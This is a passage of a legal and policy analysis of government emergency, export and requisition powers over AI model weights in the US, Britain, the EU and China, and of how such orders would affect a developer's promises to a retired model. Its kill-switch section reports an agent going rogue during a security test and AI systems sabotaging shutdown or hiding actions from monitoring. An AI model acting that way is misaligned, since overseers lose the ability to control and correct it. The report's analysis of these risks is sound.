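The company therefore had little prospect of compensation. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court awarded nothing to a gun importer whose permits the government had withdrawn, because the importer had no property right to import the guns. Selling a model to foreigners depends on the government's permission in much the same way.

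The order required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model's weights to any destination in the world, so it could not lawfully have put a spare copy in a Swiss vault that June. This restriction does not depend on the doubtful claim that answering a question is an export, since sending the weights abroad plainly is one. A developer that wants a foreign backup would have to create it before such an order arrives, while export rules still allow it. A promise to keep running a model is more vulnerable to such an order, which can make the model unusable in an evening.

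### Early access under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out compulsory controls. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The scheme has three steps:

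1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence, uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, which might include the operators of power grids or banks.

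Under the order's disclaimer, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer is less protective than it seems, because it limits only what officials can do under that section and does not affect the powers that Congress gave Commerce in 2018. So Lutnick's letter did not contradict it, even though the letter explicitly demanded a licence.

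Fable 5 could not have gone through the new scheme, because agencies had until 1 August to design it. Anthropic had nevertheless let American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent an order after the release.

The order refers to "access" to a model, which could mean sending questions to the developer's servers or receiving a copy of the weights on a government network. Only a copy would let officials retrain the model. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray notes that the details were still to be negotiated. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would attract attackers.

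### A voluntary scheme with an export threat behind it

Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A coalition from the left and right called for its release. Large developers had seen it in advance, but most open-source developers had not. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) considered this unfair to smaller competitors.

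It was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect the British institute that helped test Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also called the result de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only.

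Kessler gave the best evidence for that description. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its newest models for more than two weeks would think carefully before refusing such a request.

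The administration can fairly reply that no law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, and that a company that skips the tests commits no offence. As far as is publicly known, it has used the export power against only one developer's models. But a formal licensing system would normally give developers published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

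### Developments to December

In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on company controls and outside auditors. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the announced milestones would give the government model weights.

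Commerce was also extending controls from goods to remote use. On 16 November it issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. If Congress passes it, a developer could argue that Congress legislates explicitly when it wants to control remote access, and did not do so for models in 2018.

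The incoming Democratic majority may write broader rules. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. That power would give an order like the one in June a clearer legal basis, and perhaps give developers a procedure for contesting it.

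### Proposals for deeper control

Some proposals would give the state a lasting role inside AI companies or replace the companies altogether. These proposals differ most in who would hold the weights.

| Proposal | Custody of the weights | New legislation |
|---|---|---|
| State-run security | The developer keeps them in premises that officials help to guard | Not for advice or contract terms; probably needed to put guards and vetting on an unwilling developer |
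| Soft nationalisation | The developer keeps them but may need consent to release, move or sell them | Not for conditions that the developer accepts; needed for a general veto |
| Central state project | The project holds them, probably at a government site | Funding from Congress, and a statute to make unwilling developers join |
| Public ownership | A public body owns them | Needed for a compulsory purchase; a willing sale still requires money from Congress |

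Of the proposals for state control, **state-run security** has the narrowest aim. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the federal government must treat laboratory security as a national-security responsibility, not a private business decision. Economic incentives support their argument. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the developer loses some sales but the whole country bears the military risk, so the developer will tend to spend too little on protection. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies could not withstand attacks by the most capable states without help from the national-security community.

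The objection is that whoever guards a building controls who enters it. Vetting could exclude foreign researchers, as the June order briefly did, and officials with permanent access to the machines would find it easier to copy model weights. The rules for nuclear power stations are less intrusive. The government sets demanding security standards, but the private operator employs the guards and keeps control of the plant. Congress had to pass a statute to create that system.

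**Soft nationalisation** means gradual government control without a transfer of ownership. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written by Cheng and Katzke for the research group Convergence Analysis, presents it largely as a forecast. They expected the US government to combine measures such as oversight, security requirements and influence over company decisions, because this would meet most of its security aims with less disruption than taking over the laboratories. The export order, early testing and the September accord fit that forecast fairly well.

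A government can obtain much of this control by agreement. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The government had leverage because the foreign takeover needed its approval. A golden share in an AI developer could leave the weights with the developer but let officials veto their transfer to a foreign trustee.

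Supporters value the flexibility, and competition between developers would continue. But control through many small agreements is hard to see and challenge. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes how interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules, already shape the industry. A developer that broke a promise under this kind of pressure might be unable to show that the government caused the breach.

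**A central state project** would bring the most advanced AI development under one organisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would create one by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not protect such powerful systems from Chinese spies and should not decide alone how to use them. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

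The original Manhattan Project shows how government custody of AI weights might work. Companies such as DuPont used their own staff to run factories for the government, which owned both the factories and the plutonium. AI developers could likewise run a model whose weights were kept in a government building. They might join willingly in return for chips, power and protection, and the Defense Production Act's permanent section on voluntary agreements could shield some of their cooperation from antitrust law.

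Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) tentatively opposes centralisation. A single project could give a few people enormous power, and its effect on security is uncertain because it would have fewer sites to defend but would be a much more attractive target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would also provoke rivals into sabotage or escalation. Better security would address Aschenbrenner's worry about spies more easily than merging every laboratory would, but it would not address his worry about private companies making decisions of war and peace.

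**Public ownership** is the most far-reaching proposal. Its supporters argue that the public should control, and receive the profits from, a technology that may displace workers and endanger everyone. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes a milder version, in which the government would build and run its own AI systems alongside private ones. Congress would have to fund this, but the weights of existing models would stay with their current holders.

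Buying an existing company would be very expensive. Anthropic's latest valuation, in June, was above 900 billion dollars, close to the American defence budget for 2025. The government took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 with Intel's agreement, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already funded. But a minority stake carries no right to a company's files. Under the steel seizure precedent, a president would need authorisation from Congress to take over an unwilling developer.

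Public ownership would also remove a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms in February because it was a private company with other customers. The government could fire the head of a public laboratory who refused the same request. Defenders of public ownership would answer that elected officials should make such decisions, and that Congress could write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into the law that created the laboratory. Those limits would bind a president more firmly than a contract if Congress passed them and the courts enforced them.

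Congress has nationalised a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country, with compensation for the previous owners, and private companies could not own nuclear fuel again until 1964. A similar act for AI would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't count copies of a weights file the way they can weigh plutonium.

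## Emergency powers over computing and data in Britain, the European Union and China

Each copy of a model's weights is subject to the emergency laws of the country where it is stored. British ministers can make almost any order, but only for a few weeks at a time. The European Union can give some chip orders priority, but it leaves requisition to its member states. China can requisition equipment for as long as a mobilisation lasts, and other Chinese laws apply to data in peacetime.

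### Britain: almost any order, for 30 days

Britain's general emergency statute, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, lets the government make temporary emergency regulations that can do nearly anything an act of Parliament could. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch might cause serious damage.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Threats to human welfare include disruption to communications, energy or the supply of money. A cyberattack that stopped bank payments could therefore qualify without the threat of war that the American power over wire communications would require. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the need for new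 rules must be urgent. Ministers don't have to rely on an existing law if it would be too slow or might not work well enough.

Section 22 allows regulations for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)", and for its destruction on the same terms. English courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property, so a developer might argue that a weights file isn't covered. The argument would probably fail, because the list in section 22 only gives examples of a much wider power. Ministers could order a data centre to hand over a copy of the file, delete it or run it for the government. They could also suspend any copyright or trade-secret rules that prevented this.

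The act restricts this power mainly through time limits and parliamentary approval. Regulations last at most 30 days, counting the day they are made. They lapse sooner if both Houses have not approved them within seven days, counting the day they are put before Parliament. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it has to be recalled. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but they need both Houses' approval again.

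The act also provides that the end of the regulations does not affect anything already done under them. If officials deleted the weights on 2 March, Parliament's refusal to approve the regulations a week later would not undo the deletion.

Ministers must declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down for breaching it, though it can't strike down an act of Parliament. These limits make confiscation without payment harder than section 22 suggests. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about nationalised shipbuilders and aircraft makers, the European Court of Human Rights held that taking property without a payment reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate. But it accepted a formula that gave some owners much less than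 they claimed.

British law has its own counterpart to the steel seizure case. The army took over a London hotel in 1916 and denied any legal duty to pay for it, claiming to act under the Crown's prerogative. In *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords ruled that the Crown could not use the prerogative to avoid a statute that covered the subject and required compensation. But Parliament can override such rulings. In 1964 the Lords held that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942, and the next year Parliament cancelled the claim with a retrospective law.

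The government did not use these powers even for the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls them a last resort. The office asked for views on the act between July and October 2026 and is considering extensions to it. Any change to the act itself would need new legislation.

### The European Union: priority for chips

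The EU's main power over computing hardware is in the Chips Act of 2023 and applies only in a semiconductor crisis, when a serious disruption leaves chips so scarce that critical sectors can't get, repair or maintain essential products. The European Commission needs concrete and reliable evidence before it proposes activating the crisis stage. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then decides by qualified majority. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months unless the Council extends it.

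The Commission can then issue a priority-rated order, which requires a chip plant to accept an order and fill it ahead of other work. This is much like a rated order under the Defense Production Act, but it binds far fewer companies. The Commission can impose it on plants with a special status under the EU Chips Act, and on chip companies that agreed they could receive such orders in return for public support. It must hear the company first, set a fair and reasonable price, and drop the order if the plant can't fill it or would suffer particular hardship. A company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day it fails to comply.

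As in the United States, displaced customers can't claim damages for breaches that compliance made necessary. The European text expressly limits this protection to what the order required, so a plant could not use a small order as an excuse to abandon a large contract.

The orders cover chips and the materials for making them, so they don't reach a data centre's computing time or the files on its disks. A data centre might benefit from them, since digital infrastructure is one of the critical sectors for which the Commission can order chips. The benefit would be small for AI. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, and a priority order to a factory in Dresden can't speed up production in Taiwan.

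That document, published on 3 June 2026, would replace the 2023 act. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that it would keep the test for a crisis but let the Commission send priority orders to more of the supply chain, including some makers of equipment and materials. It was still a proposal when the law firm wrote on 27 August.

A second law, EUR-Lex's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), covers crises that disrupt trade across the EU but leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. It provides for priority-rated requests, which are weaker than orders because they bind a company only if it accepts them. Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (2024) lists "two-tier activation" as a safeguard, meaning that the Council must first declare an emergency and a further decision must then apply the particular measure.

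### What stays with member states

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state and don't interfere with national rules on property ownership. A government that wanted to requisition a data centre would therefore use its own law. France rewrote its requisition rules in 2023, and its ministers can now requisition any person, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to, among other things, activities essential to the life of the nation. Unlike the two American plant-seizure statutes, the French rules expressly mention services, so they fit cloud computing well.

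In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker headquartered in Nijmegen. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions while production continued. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November. Developers in Europe face more risk from national governments than from the EU, and the rules vary by country.

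### China: requisition under the mobilisation law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 let the state mobilise when its sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity or security was threatened. Everyone then had to accept lawful requisition of civilian resources, according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted a revised law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

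The revised law adds threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilisation. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (2026) treats these wider grounds as the key change. The change is less abrupt than that suggests, since China had already put the same phrase into its National Defense Law in 2020. The phrase is vague enough that a foreign embargo on advanced chips might count as such a threat.

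Under the draft revision of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law that lawmakers released in April (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026), the Standing Committee decides on mobilisation and the President issues the order. If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Governments at county level and above can requisition civilian resources when state reserves can't meet the need in time. The draft defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used for production, services or daily life, and exempts household necessities and the essentials of care institutions.

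Accelerators are clearly equipment. Weights are less easily classed as "materials", because the word normally means physical supplies and other articles of the draft list data and software separately. One of those articles requires companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production to give that work priority. A developer whose model helped a weapons laboratory would probably have to serve the laboratory before its other customers.

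The government must return requisitioned property after use and restore its original function. It owes fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses and for anything lost or beyond repair. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) has a similar compensation rule. A displaced customer's lost profits are unlikely to count as direct losses. The draft sets no maximum period, and mobilisation lasts until the threat ends.

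Chinese law lets owners sue over requisition and compensation decisions, but it bars suits over acts of state in national defence. A court could in principle consider whether a county government had paid enough for a server, but not whether the country should have mobilised. Chinese courts also answer to the Communist Party, so an owner could expect little help from them during a conflict.

The revised law also creates a data service system for mobilisation. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) concludes that this removes any real legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the armed forces. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies' military ties. Its reading goes well beyond the text of the April draft, which covers the system in a single sentence that places no duty on any company.

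China hardly needs mobilisation powers to obtain weights. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must cooperate when police or state security agencies require data for national security or criminal investigations. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, covers computing power, but only as infrastructure for the state to develop, according to *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026).

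### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | What it reaches | Payment | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: emergency regulations | A serious emergency and an urgent need | Almost any property or activity | Optional under the act, but human-rights law normally requires it | Both Houses must approve; courts can strike down | 30 days, repeatable |
| EU: Chips Act orders | The Council activates a semiconductor crisis | Chips and related materials from certain plants | Fair and reasonable price | Hearing beforehand; EU courts | Up to 12 months, renewable |
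| EU: priority-rated requests | The Council declares an emergency, and a further decision applies the measure | Supplies from companies that agree | Price of the order | EU courts | Up to six months, renewable |
| China: requisition | Mobilisation | Facilities, equipment, premises and materials | Fair compensation for direct losses | Limited; none over the decision to mobilise | Until the threat ends |
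| US: Defense Production Act, Title I | The President judges the order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Materials, services and facilities | Price of the order | Courts, often after compliance | No fixed limit, but Congress must keep renewing the power |
| US: wartime plant seizure | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Plants that make arms or necessary supplies | Fair rent | Courts | No fixed limit |
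| US: IEEPA | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Property with a foreign interest | Usually none for a freeze | Courts, with much deference | One year, renewable |

The British power has the broadest wording and expires soonest. Of the powers in the table, only the Defense Production Act can be used to displace a customer's computing without an emergency, a shortage or a mobilisation.

### Four copies of one model

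Suppose an American developer keeps four copies of a model's weights on rented disks in Virginia, Manchester, Paris and Shanghai.

No statute plainly lets American officials requisition the copy in Virginia. They could try to order a copy under the Defense Production Act, though the developer could contest the order, or they could use IEEPA if a foreigner had an interest in the file.

Emergency regulations could not be used against the Manchester copy in ordinary times, but in an emergency ministers could have it copied or destroyed within hours. The EU's priority orders would not apply to the file in Paris. A French decree could requisition the hosting company's machines or services, and perhaps oblige the company to copy the file.

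The Shanghai copy is the least secure. Officials could requisition the servers during a mobilisation, and state security agencies could demand the data at any time. American export controls might also have stopped the developer from sending the weights there.

None of these governments could destroy all four copies by seizing the disks on its own territory. The United States might not need to seize disks, because it could give orders to the developer.

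### The home state's hold on the developer

The American government would still control the developer almost completely. A court or agency with authority over a company can order it to act on things it controls abroad, and punish its executives at home if they refuse. In the early 1980s an American court ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, to produce records from its Caribbean branches. The bank argued that local secrecy laws prevented it from complying, but a federal appeals court upheld fines of $1.825 million against it in 1984.

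An American developer with passwords to all four data centres would have a weaker excuse for not complying, because it could delete every copy from California in minutes if a valid order required it. If the developer rented the disks from an American cloud company, officials could also go to that company, since a 2018 law makes such companies produce customers' data that they control, wherever they store it. That law only extends the reach of existing demands, mostly in criminal investigations, so it gives no general power to requisition weights.

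Host countries can resist foreign orders that reach local subsidiaries through their parent companies. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American manufacturer, to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the sale. The Treasury gave up because the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. A French court could similarly remove a local company that held a model's weights from its parent's control, though it would need a strong local interest to justify doing so.

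China's Data Security Law is more direct and forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If an American court ordered the developer to produce the Shanghai copy, the developer might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Nexperia faced a similar conflict in practice when its Chinese unit told employees to follow local managers instead of the Dutch head office.

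The EU's Chips Act provides for a similar conflict over chips. A chip company in the EU that receives another country's priority order must tell the Commission. If the foreign order would seriously affect critical sectors, the Commission can place a competing order with the same plant. The act gives the European order precedence over any other obligation, but an American court would be unlikely to accept that as an excuse if a company with American assets failed to fill an American order.

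The developer could escape this exposure only by giving up control of the weights. If an independent trustee in Manchester held the sole password and had no American staff or assets, the US government would struggle to make the trustee delete the weights. The trustee would still have to obey British ministers. American export rules might also restrict it from passing the weights to anyone in a third country, because those rules can still apply to controlled technology after it leaves the United States.

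## What each kind of order would do to a promise made to an AI system

The example promise gives the model M a fund of 10 million dollars, a stored copy of its weights until 2050, and 1,000 accelerators for 30 days in 2035. An order that ruins one part may leave the other two untouched. Money can be frozen for years and still be worth having, but the computing time must be provided in 2035, and nobody can restore the weights after the last copy is gone.

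The table shows how six orders would affect the promise. "Kept" means the developer or trustee can still do what it promised as planned. "Delayed" means it can do so once the order ends, and "defeated" means it no longer can. No court has considered a promise to an AI system, so every mark is an inference from the statutes and cases about other things, such as steel, software and oil depots.

| Order | Fund | Stored weights | Running time | Legal basis in the United States today |
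|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for the accelerators in October 2035, when M was due to run | Kept | Kept | Delayed | Clear, under the Defense Production Act |
| Compelled copy of the weights | Kept | Kept | Kept | Disputed |
| Permanent, exclusive state custody of the weights from 2030 | Kept | Defeated | Defeated | None without a new statute |
| Blocking order on the fund | Delayed | Kept | Kept | IEEPA, if a foreigner has an interest in the fund |
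| Ban on anyone running M throughout 2035 | Kept | Kept | Defeated | Doubtful; export law deals only with foreign access |
| Order to delete every copy | Kept | Defeated | Defeated | No statute that names deletion |

### A rated order for the accelerators

M's work has no priority rating, so any rated order takes precedence over it. If the government takes the machines for October, the developer can run M in November. The promise specifies only a year, so the run could start as late as 2 December and still finish on 31 December.

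M might still get its running time in October. The cloud provider in the earlier example had 60,000 accelerators left for ordinary customers after it filled the government's order. M needs less than 2 per cent of those, and the provider may choose which unrated work to protect. The running time is at serious risk only if rated orders take up nearly every suitable chip for the rest of the year. A run in January 2036 would then break the promise as written, though M would probably lose little from the delay, because stored weights don't deteriorate. M would lose more if it had wanted to run in 2035 for a particular reason, such as advising on a decision due that December.

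The government pays whoever supplies the accelerators, about $1.44 million at the rent assumed for the promise. A developer that owned them would therefore collect the money for M's lost month. The Defense Production Act would not require the developer to pass that money on to M's fund, and the act's liability shield would probably defeat a claim for damages even if M could sue.

### A compelled copy of the weights

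If officials copy the file, the developer still has the original, the chips and the staff to run it, and the trustee still has the money. The copy also gives M a backup that would survive the developer's bankruptcy.

Officials could still use the copy in a way that breaks a promise about how people use the model. Suppose the developer had also told M that nobody would use it to choose targets for weapons. Officials could train their copy to stop refusing and then use it to choose targets, while the original stayed unchanged in storage. If the developer had promised only that it would not use M this way itself, it would technically have kept its word, but M would have received much less protection than it expected.

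Anthropic's 2025 commitment covers storage, not use. In it, Anthropic also says it is exploring the idea of giving past models some concrete way to pursue their interests. The company thought this would matter more if evidence grew that models have morally relevant experiences, and if people had used them in ways that went against their interests. A government could use its copy of a model in such ways on a network Anthropic can't see.

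### Payment for using protected work

A developer that objects to the government's use of its model may have no legal remedy except money. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, the remedy for a patent owner whose invention the government uses without a licence is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". A similar suit is the only one a copyright owner can bring for infringement by the government.

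The section protects contractors too. KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that Congress amended the law in 1918 "to relieve the contractor entirely from liability of every kind" for patent infringement in government manufacturing. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* describes a February 2026 ruling for the company that worked on NASA's Mars helicopter. The company's immunity could extend even to commercial marketing of very similar technology. A defence contractor that ran M for the army would therefore have little to fear from an infringement suit.

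Section 1498 matters when the government already has a developer's file, for instance because the developer installed a model on a military network for agreed uses and officials went beyond them. It doesn't make anyone hand over a file. A copyright claim would bring only money, so a developer that wants a judge to stop the copying should challenge the government's authority for the order.

The closest modern case to a compelled copy of a model concerns TETRA, a 4DD Holdings program. According to IP Update's *Book of Wisdom*, the licence allowed the government a single backup copy, but 4DD discovered thousands of unauthorised ones. During the lawsuit, 4DD learned that the government had deleted copies from a development and test centre and destroyed evidence about them. The Court of Federal Claims imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions and awarded about $12.7 million in damages. Stanford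 Copyright and Fair Use Center's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* explains that the court based the damages on a hypothetical negotiation instead of simply applying the licence's rates.

In July 2026 an appeals court threw out the award because the judge had valued the software using later events that the parties could not have foreseen, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Copyright Judgment Against U.S. Government* (2026). He had relied partly on the fact that the government never implemented TETRA. By the same reasoning, the price of a copy of M would depend on what both sides could foresee when officials made the copy. It should not fall because officials never used M, or rise because M unexpectedly won a war.

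None of this helps a developer without a valid copyright. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a software company lost a claim against the government in March because its copyright registrations were invalid. It is unclear whether weights can be copyrighted at all. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, and the government could argue that weights have no human author because training sets them automatically. The developer would point to its engineers' choices of data and method.

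A developer could instead rely on trade-secret law, which section 1498 doesn't cover, and claim just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, as Monsanto did. In another March ruling, Bloomberg Law reports, the same appeals court agreed that the claims court had no jurisdiction over a takings claim based on patent infringement. The government might argue that a copyright owner can't bring an infringement claim as a takings claim either.

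Payment also comes late, if at all. Akin Gump's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* (2026) describes a patent suit over a COVID-19 vaccine that Moderna developed under a 2020 government contract. By July 2026, the suit had only just survived the government's motion to dismiss. Secrecy can end a claim altogether. The government defeated a suit over identification software by invoking the state secrets privilege (Lidgett, *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*, 2026). It could respond the same way to a developer whose model ran on a classified network.

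### Exclusive state custody

Suppose Congress creates a central state project in 2030 and forbids anyone else to keep the weights of advanced models. The developer hands over M's file and wipes its own disks. The project may keep the file intact until 2050, probably with better security than the developer had.

The storage promise has still failed, because the developer owed M a copy that it would look after, and the project owes M nothing. An official who wanted the disk space in 2040 could delete the file without breaking a promise to anyone. The file's existence would be enough if the developer had promised only that a copy would exist somewhere, but that would be a weaker promise, because nobody would be responsible for keeping the copy.

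The developer also can't keep its promise of running time in 2035, even if it has plenty of accelerators, unless the project lends it the file for M. Federal ownership of nuclear fuel lasted 18 years. If custody of weights lasted as long, the developer would get M back in 2048. The month of computing would then be 13 years overdue, and the storage promise would have two years left.

None of the American powers covered so far creates this kind of permanent custody. The closest is the wartime seizure of a plant, which could give the government the only copies of M for as long as it held the building. If officials eventually returned everything, the promise would only be delayed.

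### A blocking order on the fund

The fund has no deadline, so a trustee whose account is frozen can start paying again once the Treasury permits it. But that could take decades. The emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979, and one of the same length that began in 2030 would still be in force in 2076. Such a delay would defeat some of M's purposes. For example, a hospital that needed the money to open in 2031 might never open.

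A freeze on M's fund would not affect the stored weights or the running time, because the developer pays for them separately. If the trustee paid the storage company from the fund, a freeze could also lead to the loss of the weights, because the company would stop receiving rent and an ordinary contract might let it delete a non-paying customer's data. A licence to pay the bill would solve the problem if it arrived in time.

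In the example as first described, this order has no legal basis, because no foreigner has an interest in the fund.

### A directive forbidding anyone to run the model

An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which barred only foreign persons, would probably not stop M from running. M doesn't need customers, so the developer could run it for 30 days in its own data centre with only American citizens and permanent residents involved. M would lose something only if it planned to talk to a foreign person.

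No existing American statute clearly allows the government to ban everyone from running M. An allocation directive under the Defense Production Act can order a company to stop doing something, but Congress created that power so that the government could distribute resources for national defence. The government could therefore use it much more easily to obtain M's accelerators than simply to have M switched off.

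In July 2026 two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed filling the gap with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). They introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, as Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports.

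Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might restrict one capability before stopping the whole model. The developer would carry out the order itself and would have to preserve the weights and operating records and, where possible, notify affected users, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

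A shutdown order under this bill would have the same result as a ban in the table. M's weights would be safe, but M would lose its running time if the order lasted through 2035. The duty to preserve the weights makes sense regardless of any promise, because investigators would want to study a model that had escaped control.

The bill might not apply to M. Anadolu Agency reports that it would cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual gross revenue from the technology, and a retired model that runs for one month earns nothing. The government could argue that M and its successors are a single technology. Otherwise the bill would miss old models that are still dangerous but no longer sold.

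### An order to delete every copy

After deleting M, the developer could train a new model on the same data, but the new model would almost certainly have different weights. The fund survives, so a trustee with written instructions could keep spending the money as M wished. If the arrangement required the trustee to consult M, the trustee would still hold the money but could not meet that requirement.

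If a developer's promise used the same wording as Anthropic's, an order to delete a model would fall under the exception for a legal duty to delete. Complying would not break the promise, though the model would still be lost.

It is hard to find a US emergency power that would require a company to destroy a model's weights. The Defense Production Act lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities, and destroying a file is not a way of distributing it. The plant-seizure statutes let officials run a plant, and the communications statute lets them close a station or remove its equipment. Export law controls who receives the weights but does not stop an American company from keeping them.

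The best textual argument for a power to order deletion is in IEEPA, which lets the President prohibit "holding" property in which a foreign party has an interest. A developer barred from holding a file might have to erase it, but it could also comply by transferring the file to someone licensed to keep it. A court would probably also ask why Congress set such strict conditions for confiscation if the President could order destruction without meeting any of them. Of the powers described so far, only Britain's emergency regulations expressly extend to destroying property.

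A deletion order is more likely to come from ordinary law than from emergency powers. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Courts can also order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright. These remedies concern how a company made its product, and the company normally has time to contest them.

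### Caltex: destruction without payment

The strongest precedent for destroying property in an emergency comes from the fall of Manila, where Caltex, Shell and other oil companies owned terminals. According to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc* (1952), the US Army put a control officer at the terminals on 12 December 1941 and requisitioned much of the fuel. On Christmas Day its chief engineer wrote to the companies that the Army was requisitioning the depots and would handle any destruction. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt and got one in pencil. On 31 December, as Japanese troops entered the city, the Army blew up the terminals.

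After the war the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The companies won in the Court of Claims but lost 7–2 in the Supreme Court, according to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. The Court ruled six months after its June decision in the steel seizure case. Vinson, who had sided with Truman in that case, wrote the opinion, and Black and Douglas, who had ruled against Truman, dissented.

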